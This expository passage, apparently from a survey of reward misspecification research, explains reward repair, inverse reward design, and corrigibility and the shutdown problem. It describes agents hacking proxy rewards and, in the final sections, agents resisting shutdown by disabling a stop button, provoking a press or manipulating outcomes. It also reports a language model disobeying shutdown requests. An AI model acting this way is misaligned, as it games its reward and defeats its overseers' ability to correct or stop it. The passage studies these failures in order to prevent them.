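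Each round of their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), begins by training a policy on the current reward. The algorithm then runs this policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates human decisions. Raters compare episodes from the two and say which they prefer. Finally, the algorithm refits $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far.

To fit $g$, it minimises a loss with three parts. Write $g(\tau)$ for the discounted total of the correction over an episode $\tau$, $D^+$ for the pairs of episodes that the original proxy ranks as the rater does, and $D^-$ for the other pairs. Leaving ties aside, the loss is

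$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2.$$

The first part is the usual loss for learning from comparisons and is small when the corrected reward agrees with the raters. The second keeps the correction near zero where the proxy was right. Where the proxy was wrong, the third keeps the correction near zero on the better episode.

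Suppose the proxy gives 7 to an episode in which cars block a ramp and 5 to one from the reference policy, and the rater prefers the second. The algorithm could fix the order by raising the 5 or lowering the 7. The third part favours lowering the 7, because raising the 5 would encourage the agent to copy the reference policy. The proxy's other high-scoring options keep their scores, so the agent tries one of them next. Lowering scores suits proxies that are too generous. To allow for proxies that are too harsh in places, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as $D^+$ grows.

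Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks, three of them in the simulators that Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues had used.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out their political cost | Imitates real governments |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost ahead of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
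| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Waters only some of them |

A program simulated the raters by comparing true returns and making some random errors. Each round used 361 to 6,241 comparisons, depending on the task.

Some of the rival methods learnt a reward from scratch, and others kept the proxy but penalised departures from the reference policy. The most similar method was *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which also adds a learned correction to a prior reward. As a baseline here, it compared pairs of episodes from its own policy, choosing those on which its networks disagreed most.

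PBRR matched or beat every other method on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. After two updates it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch performed equally well. In a larger experiment with nine random seeds, no other method was significantly better at any point after the first round of comparisons.

The tomato grid shows how the other methods went wrong. The residual reward model's first policy headed for the sprinkler. Raters preferred the episodes in which it happened to pass more tomatoes on the way, so the reward for those squares rose, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that started from scratch had learnt to reward standing on any tomato square, so its agent stayed on one. Marklund and colleagues describe the same confusion of means and ends. When the researchers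 removed the second and third parts of PBRR's loss, the reward rose along the reference policy's route and the agent copied that route.

The reference policy does not have to be good, since replacing it with a randomly initialised network made little difference. The proxy reward matters more. When the proxy was a random network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid. The method therefore repairs a reward that is already partly right, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest learning from scratch when no such reward exists.

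### What the repair guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved two kinds of guarantee. The first limits total regret over $T$ rounds to roughly a multiple of $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. It assumes that an episode's return is a weighted sum of known features, and that the algorithm switches to comparing the most informative pair of policies when the usual pair would provide too little information. The four main experiments left out this extra exploration, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

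The second guarantee applies to the version without extra exploration. If a round of repair leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes, judge each episode by its regret against the best possible policy, and compare every possible pair of episodes from the two policies. It also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with all their answers. The simulated raters made mistakes and compared episodes by total reward rather than regret. Even when the assumptions hold, the policy is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy, which is easy if the reference policy is a random network.

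Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards, using new random seeds, to check for the fragility that McKinney and colleagues had found in learned rewards. The new policies came close to optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Training for longer did no harm in the traffic task and helped in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell when training ran well past the number of steps used during the repair, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend stopping at about that number. The decline fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, since longer optimisation can reach behaviour that no rater has compared.

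New seeds change the network's starting weights and the random events in training, but the roads and patients behave as before, so retraining with them does not test the correction in a changed environment. The correction may also fail there because comparing whole episodes constrains only its total. In the delivery robot's first building, such a comparison could show that the left-hand route deserves less reward, but not whether to deduct it for the ward or for the left turn.

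### Discounting rewards where the model is uncertain

PBRR corrects an error after the agent has exploited it. Two methods from 2026 try to weaken the incentive earlier. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread of those estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. Singha sets $\lambda$ to 2 and both weights to 0.5. With $\sigma_m=0.5$ and $\sigma_h=1$, an action with an estimated value of 8 scores 3.2. An action with an estimated value of 5 but with $\sigma_m=\sigma_h=0.1$ scores about 4.2, so it ranks above the first.

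When values are negative, the formula can rank a worse action higher because its value is uncertain. An action worth −10 with the larger spreads scores −4, above an action that is certainly worth −5. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

In gridworlds with "trap" squares that give a misleading reward, the method greatly reduced visits to the traps. On a 10 × 10 grid, its agents made 274 visits in the last 100 episodes, against about 4,290 for a standard Q-learning network. It is less clear that they did the task. On a 6 × 6 grid, the average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal would score the same −4.0. The reported training return of 9.1 suggests that the agent reached the goal, but this is hard to reconcile with the true return, because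 the agent hardly ever entered the trap.

The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates or the annotators disagree. The experiment made this true by design, because one simulated annotator was five times noisier in the traps than elsewhere. In practice, estimates or annotators can agree and still be wrong. For example, everyone who reads the hospital's reward will agree that turning right earns a bonus of 4, so disagreement would not reveal that error.

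Singha disturbed the agent's state once during training and found that the agent recovered more steadily than the baseline. This did not test a trained policy in a new environment. In such an environment, disagreement between value estimates might well flag unfamiliar situations, but it would not flag a familiar reward that was no longer appropriate.

### Checking each new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method that screens experience before the agent learns from it. MCVL first trains a reward model and value estimates on data that contain no reward hacking. When the agent later receives a reward that differs from the model's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates both resulting policies and scores them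 with the current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score.

If these scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, an accepted experience can make the forecast policy at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the alternative, because each of the two scores can be wrong by $\varepsilon$. This bound depends heavily on having a good estimate of true utility for both policies, including one that may have learnt a new exploit.

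The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In the gridworlds, agents trained first in a safe version without the exploit, then in the full version. One task was to push a box upwards. The full version added a square that gave a reward of 5, and the most rewarding way to use it moved the box down. For the robots, the initial data came from random behaviour because it rarely triggered the false bonuses. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws, while MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a tomato-watering task, though, it did so only with a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

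A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training, dropped the check, and let the policy keep learning from the frozen model. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection came from the clean data. The check clearly helped in a gridworld where the training reward penalised a shortcut only when a supervisor was present. The agent with the frozen model did far worse there.

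Moving from the safe version to the full one changes the environment, so MCVL has some evidence under a shift, which PBRR and Singha's method lack. But the agent keeps learning after the change, so the experiments test whether it picks up a new exploit, not whether a finished policy still works. The check was less reliable under larger shifts. It detected exploits less consistently when the researchers raised the number of supervisors from one to ten, a purely visual change, and when they removed two walls, which opened another route.

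MCVL also preserves whatever the agent already values. In a boat-racing game, an agent learnt to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the race. Opryshko and colleagues note that MCVL's check would not reject this behaviour if the initial data had taught the reward model to assign high reward to boosts.

### When patching converges

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two toy cases, one where repair succeeds and one where it stalls. An agent chooses among four destinations, and the reference policy always goes to C. The numbers are illustrative.

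| Destination | Proxy | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| C (reference) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The agent first goes to A. The rater prefers C, so the algorithm lowers A's reward below 3, and the agent moves to D. In case 1, D is the best destination, so one comparison has repaired the reward. (With 100 destinations, it would take 50 random pairwise comparisons on average to include A.) In case 2, the rater prefers D to C and the proxy also ranks D above C, so the repair stops and the agent never tries B, which is worth 9.

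In a setting this simple, with accurate raters, the agent can choose each destination that is worse than the reference at most once, because the comparison then moves that destination permanently below C. Patching must therefore converge to something at least as good as the reference. But if the proxy overrates a thousand bad destinations, patching may take a thousand rounds. Real behaviour varies continuously, so the variants may be endless. Patching then converges in practice only if each correction also lowers the reward of similar failures that nobody has seen. For example, after the agent breaks a white vase, the correction must penalise breaking vases of any colour. Someone must also recognise each new failure, which gets harder if later exploits look more compliant, as they did in the language-model experiments.

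Convergence in one environment is also weak evidence that the reward is right about options the agent couldn't reach there. Suppose a fifth destination, with a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −5, lies behind a door that stayed locked throughout the repair, so no rater compared it with C. If someone unlocks the door, an agent that maximises the repaired reward will go to the fifth destination. One more comparison would correct the reward, but only after the agent has gone through the door and only if somebody is still checking.

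## Can an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants?

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true utility instead of maximising it literally. The evidence covers only the environment the designer had in mind. A designer who has never seen what lies behind a locked door, for example, cannot have meant anything by the reward her formula gives for going through it. If she would have been satisfied with the behaviour she saw in training under either of two possible utilities, the reward she wrote gives little reason to prefer one over the other, even if it matches one of them exactly.

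They compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the agent takes into account what other rewards the designer might have written and whether they would have made any difference in training.

### From one written reward to many possible ones

Describe each course of behaviour $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and let the true utility be a weighted sum $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$. The designer writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that these weights produce there. The observation model assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if its behaviour in training is truly good:

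$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

The number $\beta$ expresses her skill. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate $w$:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\int\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\phi_{w'}\big)\,dw',$$

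where $\phi_{w'}$ is the average features of the behaviour that another proxy $w'$ would have produced. Without the normalising constant $Z(w)$, a candidate that gave a high reward to everything would look like an excellent explanation of any proxy.

$Z(w)$ is hard to compute because the integral runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and the agent must solve a planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other integrates over possible behaviours, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out what it would do in training under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. Many rewards fit one expert's behaviour in one environment,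 and the agent keeps all of them as possibilities.

### A robot that has never seen lava

Suppose a training map has a dirt route with a true value of 5, a grass route with a true value of 1, and no lava. The designer can write a proxy that sends the robot along either route, and she writes the one for dirt. The robot considers two hypotheses, that lava is harmless and that crossing it reduces the true value by 20, and initially gives the second a probability of 10%. With $\beta=1$, her choice has probability $e^5/(e^5+e^1)\approx0.98$ under both hypotheses, so the probability that lava is dangerous stays at 10%, and the lack of a lava penalty in her reward is not evidence that lava is safe.

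The robot does learn about grass. If the grass route were really worth 7, the probability of her choice would have been only $e^5/(e^5+e^7)\approx0.12$.

Now the robot reaches a new map with a short route across lava and a longer one around it.

| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava costs 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 8 | −12 | 6 | −12 |
| Around it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

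A robot that maximises the average still drives into the lava. Averaging over possible rewards amounts to planning with a single reward, the mean one, so all the work of tracking uncertainty is lost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of weights from the posterior and chose the behaviour with the best worst case:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w\in\{w_i\}}w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

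This robot goes around.

Worst-case planning can also fail if it uses a poor reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to other rewards. Suppose we measure both routes relative to the one across the lava. That route now scores 0 under both hypotheses, and the detour scores −4 or 16. The worst cases are 0 and −4, so the robot drives into the lava again, even though the world and the hypotheses haven't changed. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features from training worked best, perhaps because the new maps usually still had a route much like the old ones. They also found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step, because otherwise a single sampled reward has to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

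### Lavaland

*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 5% lava, with the rest split between dirt and grass in the same proportions. The paper reports how often the robot entered lava.

In the side-effects version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but lava first appeared in the test. In the reward-hacking version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would drive straight to the lava. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reduced entries into lava in both versions. In the first, the robot could not rule out a penalty for lava. In the second, it could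 not tell which sensor's readings the designer meant to reward, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Giving the robot a lava indicator is a strong assumption when the designer has forgotten that lava exists. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, inverse reward design worked about as well as before. It did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and then rewarded the classifier's output. On a typical map, the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse with the classifier-based reward.

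These results concern only objective error, because the robot plans afresh on each map and has no trained policy that could misgeneralise. They also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner after comparing several on the first two versions, and no human wrote any of the rewards.

### The price of caution

A robot that avoids whatever it cannot evaluate will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. This follows from the rule. In the example above, adding a third hypothesis that lava is worth 100 would leave the worst case at −12.

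The downside of avoiding the unfamiliar depends on how often it turns out to be good and how long the detours are. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) compared a cautious robot with a less cautious alternative in three scenarios. The cautious robot took significantly less risk in all three, and its path was significantly longer only in the one where it went around some mud. With five runs per condition, though, the tests could have missed a small difference.

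*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) suggests a useful way to separate two sources of regret. It measures regret for a planner that ignores uncertainty and for a cautious planner using the same posterior. The first figure is how much the robot loses because its beliefs about the reward are wrong. The second figure minus the first is how much regret caution adds or removes.

### A separate reward for each environment

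More evidence would reduce the need for caution, and designers could supply it in a form they may find easier. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a different reward for each training environment. The rewards may contradict one another, because each only has to produce good behaviour in its own environment. With $N$ environments, the robot multiplies the evidence:

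$$P(w\mid\tilde w_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i).$$

This could help the delivery robot whose designer added a bonus of 4 for turning right. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that the hospital dislikes traffic through the ward and that it values right turns as much as the bonus implies. In each building, the designer can write a reward that sends the robot left or one that sends it right. With $\beta=1$, seeing her choose the reward that sends it right in the first building raises the probability of the ward hypothesis only to 53%. If she then writes a reward that sends the robot left in the building where the ward is on the right, the probability rises to 90%, even though neither reward would work in the other building.

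Ratner and colleagues compared writing one reward for all the environments with writing a separate reward for each. They tested 30 people on gridworlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm working near a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Separate rewards also did better when the robot treated the single reward as evidence in the same way, so the gain didn't come from the inference alone. However, the researchers showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to produce, which real designers have to work out for themselves.

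The advantage of writing a separate reward for each environment was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. When every environment contained all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the single one, and the methods performed about equally. Environments where many different rewards produced the right behaviour were easy to design for, but they led to more regret later because success there ruled out fewer rewards.

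These robots planned with the mean of the posterior, so they had no special caution about terrain missing from every training map.

### Asking about behaviour that isn't the best

Even a perfectly skilled designer reveals little by writing one good reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants an assistant to book cheap flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best option is a nonstop flight for $7, and penalties for price and stops are enough to make the assistant choose it. Alice doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later books one. Inverse reward design would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, but the method couldn't resolve that uncertainty.

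Their method does so by restricting her choices. It offers Alice two reward functions, one that would pick an overnight flight for $6 and one that would pick a daytime flight for $8. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the second shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. The algorithm selects the set of rewards $\mathcal Q$ whose answer $a$ should tell it most about the true reward:

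$$H[a\mid\mathcal Q]-\mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[a\mid\mathcal Q,r^*]\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, so the first term favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. The second discounts questions that are unpredictable only because the designer would be guessing.

In simulations with 100 flights or a 10 × 10 grid of hot and cold objects, asking designers to choose from small sets of options outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even with random questions. Selecting questions for the information they would provide worked substantially better and often recovered the true reward. Simulated designers answered all the questions and made errors at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed.

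The method cannot help with lava that is absent from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues point out that questions about behaviour in that environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature it lacks. They suggest designing new environments to ask about, but someone would first have to think of including lava.

### Guessing the intent behind a demonstration

Language models can supply information that a designer forgot to mention. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses one to extend a robot's learned reward to new objects. The language model infers a person's intent by comparing their demonstrations with default behaviour in the same scenes. For example, if someone puts a paintbrush in a bag, the model might infer that they want to pack art supplies. When new objects appear, it matches each to a training object with the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot then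 scores modelling clay as if it were a paintbrush, using the original reward without retraining.

In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, Amin and colleagues measured how often the reward favoured the behaviour the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks (carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill) and by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer. Matching objects by appearance confused paintbrushes with broomsticks, and matching by words confused them with toothbrushes. A language model without the inferred intent also did worse, often because it failed to recognise relevant objects.

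They also showed that if the reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of dissimilarity, the error from scoring a new state as if it were a training state is at most $L$ times the dissimilarity between them. This bound helps only if the similarity measure is right, and that measure depends on the guessed intent. A paintbrush in a bag fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but clay belongs in the bag only under the first. A robot using inverse reward design would keep both possibilities, whereas GIFT commits to one interpretation and, as Amin and colleagues note, cannot yet decline to act when it is unsure.

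### Concepts whose features come apart

The paintbrush is an example of a wider problem that some AI safety researchers call model splintering. Most of the words people use to describe what they want refer to several features that usually occur together. Happy people, for example, tend to smile, say they are happy and rate an experience well. If an AI system earns reward when customers click "I'm happy with that interaction", then in training it may make no difference whether the reward is for clicks, smiles or contentment. It does make a difference outside training, when a contented customer leaves without clicking or a bored one clicks at random. The reward has splintered when several natural ways of extending it give the same rewards on all the training data but different rewards in new situations.

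One proposed measure of splintering compares what an agent could achieve under each candidate reward separately with what it could achieve under their weighted average. Let $f(r)$ be the weight on candidate $r$, with weights that add up to 1, and $m(r)$ the best return available under it. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)-m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big).$$

The delivery robot gives equal weight to the true utility and the reward with the right-turn bonus. In the first building, the best returns under the two are 5 and 9, which average 7. Turning right also earns 7 under the averaged reward, so the measure is zero, because turning right is best under both. In the building with the relocated ward, the best returns are 7 and 9, which average 8, but the best return under the averaged reward is 7. The measure rises to 1, and the robot can infer that its reward no longer determines what it should do.

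Proponents of value extrapolation want the agent to respond to this signal by becoming more cautious and asking people questions that would distinguish between the candidates. It would also learn how people extend their own values, for instance by asking why they cared about smiles, and eventually extend them without help. Inverse reward design assumes that a true reward exists and the agent is uncertain about it, whereas value extrapolation allows that people may not yet have decided what they want in a situation nobody has met. Questions are then risky as well as useful, because a capable agent could predict which answer each wording would produce and so choose its own reward through the way it asks.

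A toy game illustrates how an agent might correct itself. The player is meant to help small figures escape, and a yellow bar grows with each rescue. A learned reward responded mostly to the yellow bar, but even more strongly to a large yellow frowning face that appeared whenever the player blew up a figure. The agent therefore learnt to blow them all up. A simple classifier easily distinguished the agent's high-scoring moments from those in the human's demonstrations. Retraining the reward with the agent's moments labelled as bad, then planning with the lower of the two rewards, restored nearly ideal play. But the agent had only detected that its successes looked unusual, and a good new way of rescuing everyone would also have looked unusual.

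### Reward models that extend too far

Ordinary neural networks can extend rewards to new situations, sometimes very well, without treating them as evidence of what the designer wants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it could observe its reward only in the left half. It watered plants properly in both halves. The reward model's average squared error where rewards were hidden was 1.004 times its error where they were visible, which is almost perfect generalisation.

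Then they put four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1 instead of 1, but the robot never observed this penalty, and it watered cacti about as often as plants. The error ratio exceeded two billion, mainly because the error on visible rewards was almost zero. Mistaking −1 for 1 gives a squared error of only 4, though the mistake was as bad as it could be. The network treated cacti as plants even though they had a different code in the robot's observations, which gave it the information it needed to treat them as new.

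This is strong evidence against expecting values to extrapolate correctly by default. A reward model can be right about half of a room where no reward was ever given, yet wrong about the first new kind of object.

Caution reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In another version, the robot learnt about both plants and cacti, then met five unfamiliar plant types in the unmonitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same data. At each step of planning, they sampled ten and improved the policy against the worst five, or against the single worst. The policy based on one reward model watered one unfamiliar type 4.0 times per episode, nearly as often as it watered ordinary plants in that half. Both cautious policies cut this to about 0.8. They also watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model policy did, so caution had no obvious drawback here, although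 combining many models may itself have improved accuracy.

Planning for the worst model was barely better than planning for the worst five, which suggests that most of the 500 models shared the same error. The code for the overwatered type was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, so networks trained to avoid cacti could easily have rated it as an especially good plant. Worst-case planning protects an agent only if at least one of its candidate rewards penalises the danger.

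### What the agent must already know

Inverse reward design has the same weakness, and it also needs an accurate account of how the reward came about. Suppose the earlier robot, which gives dangerous lava a probability of 10%, wrongly believes that the designer tested her reward on the new map, lava included. Her reward sends robots across the lava there. If lava carried a penalty of 20, she would almost never have accepted a reward that did this, so the robot concludes that the chance of danger is about one in 80 million. A sample from this posterior will contain no hypothesis in which lava is dangerous, so even the worst-case planner will drive into the lava.

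The robot can also be wrong about what the designer was able to choose. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes experiments in which a simulated person and a robot have different ideas of the person's options. For example, the person may be unable to move diagonally while the robot assumes they can. The robot could then mistake the person's longer route for a sign that they dislike the squares on the diagonal.

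The standard model also treats a designer's errors as random slips. Real designers probably forget the same things repeatedly, in which case a robot given ten rewards would count ten independent pieces of evidence when it really had one. *Mavrl* (2026) relaxes part of this by learning a separate model of how each type of feedback relates to the reward, instead of fixing the models in advance. In work on inverse reinforcement learning, small errors in the model of a person led to only small errors in the inferred reward, provided that the model met certain conditions. That offers little reassurance about a robot that is wrong about which maps the designer tested, because that error is large.

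Finally, the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland described terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested their algorithm on a true reward that depended on combinations of features, but let it consider only weighted sums. With more data it became confident, yet it still had high regret in new environments. Letting it consider combinations fixed this, even though the questions still used only weighted sums.

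A more general way of widening the set of candidates has the same limit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst reward among all those with a given correlation to the proxy, which avoids modelling the designer. This method is also expected to perform poorly when the chosen features have little to do with the true reward. If the delivery robot's features include steps and right turns but not wards, no candidate reward can take wards into account, though they are the one thing the hospital cares about. The robot may then be quite certain that it should turn right in the building where the ward has moved.

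## Does a reward built to make an agent accept correction hold up in new environments?

When the patched delivery robot drives through the relocated ward, the hospital will want to switch it off and change its reward. The repair methods described so far depend on people being able to do this. But the robot's current reward gives it an incentive to resist. If staff switch it off, it will make no more deliveries, and if they change its reward, it will stop turning right, which its current reward favours. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any goal creates this incentive, because an agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps pursuing it. Even an agent that knows its designers meant something else has this incentive, since it judges the change by its current goal. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this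 incentive.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains one sense in which "most" reward functions lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Formal models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. Other actions keep more options open, so only fairly particular reward functions make shutdown the best choice. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to states that never came up in training. If a reward function makes shutdown best in such a state, a second function can be made by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another unvisited state that the agent can return to repeatedly. Under the second function, shutdown is no longer best if the agent discounts the future only slightly. Both functions fit the training data, and if there are ten states to swap with, each function that favours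 shutdown has ten counterparts that don't.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument treats every reward that fits the training data as equally likely. Real learners carry lessons over to new cases, so an agent that has learnt not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's preferences has a reason to comply. That is true, but it helps least when the agent has the wrong goal, which is when people most need to correct it. In practice, obedience also depends on the setting. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven current language models usually obeyed shutdown requests, but one of them disobeyed 0.9% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another.

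### Why a fixed bonus fails

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose staff will press the robot's stop button with probability one half, and the robot's reward is $V$ for working the rest of its shift or $b$ for shutting down. The robot can leave the button alone, disable it, or behave so badly that staff are certain to press it. Disabling the button and misbehaving each reduce the reward by 1, so the three options have expected rewards of $(V+b)/2$, $V-1$ and $b-1$. The robot therefore leaves the button alone only if $b$ is between $V-2$ and $V+2$.

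| Hospital | Bonus | Leave button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ($V=5$) | 5 | **5** | 4 | 4 |
| Quiet | 12 | 8.5 | 4 | **11** |
| Quiet | 20 | 12.5 | 4 | **19** |
| Busy ($V=20$) | 5 | 12.5 | **19** | 4 |
| Busy | 12 | 16 | **19** | 11 |
| Busy | 20 | **20** | 19 | 19 |

The quiet hospital needs a bonus between 3 and 7 and the busy one needs a bonus between 18 and 22, so no fixed bonus works in both. A compromise of 12 is too high for the quiet hospital and too low for the busy one. These failures are all objective error. The workable range is even narrower if disabling the button or provoking a press reduces the agent's reward by only 0.1, because the bonus must then be within 0.2 of $V$.

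Soares and colleagues proved the general result that an agent will, if it can, give up some reward to make a button press less likely when the shutdown reward is low enough, and more likely when it is high enough. They warn that an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it. They also doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would help, since the agent could turn to the nearest unblocked strategy.

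Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept one side of the dilemma and propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this can overcome the worry about manipulation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, reply that such a system might still misbehave deliberately, or do serious harm so that nobody could ever turn it back on.

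### Compensation that adjusts to the environment

In the table, the right bonus is simply the value of what the robot gives up. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the payment in this way. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action $a_1$, people press the button or not, and the agent acts again. $U_N$ is its normal utility and $U_S$ is a utility that rewards shutting down properly. The agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where

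$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The first term gives the agent the reward it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts whatever reward it expects from shutting down. The robot now expects 5 in the quiet hospital and 20 in the busy one, whether or not staff press the button. Disabling the button or provoking a press lowers its reward by 1 in either hospital. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that before a press it will not give up any reward merely to change the chance of one.

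The guarantee depends on recalculating $f$ as circumstances change. If the designer calculates $f$ only once, in the quiet hospital, it becomes a fixed bonus of 5 and fails in the busy one. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose from shutdown. When $f$ is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that sets $f$ to the reward the agent would expect after reaching a state where people can press the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid those states.

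Even when the calculation is right, the agent behaves before any press as if nobody will ever press the button, and this can lead it to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value without a press is then 10, and the agent receives 10 in compensation after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck, so that people would shut it down. The agent has little to gain from this in an environment where little depends on luck, so a designer who tested it there could miss the problem.

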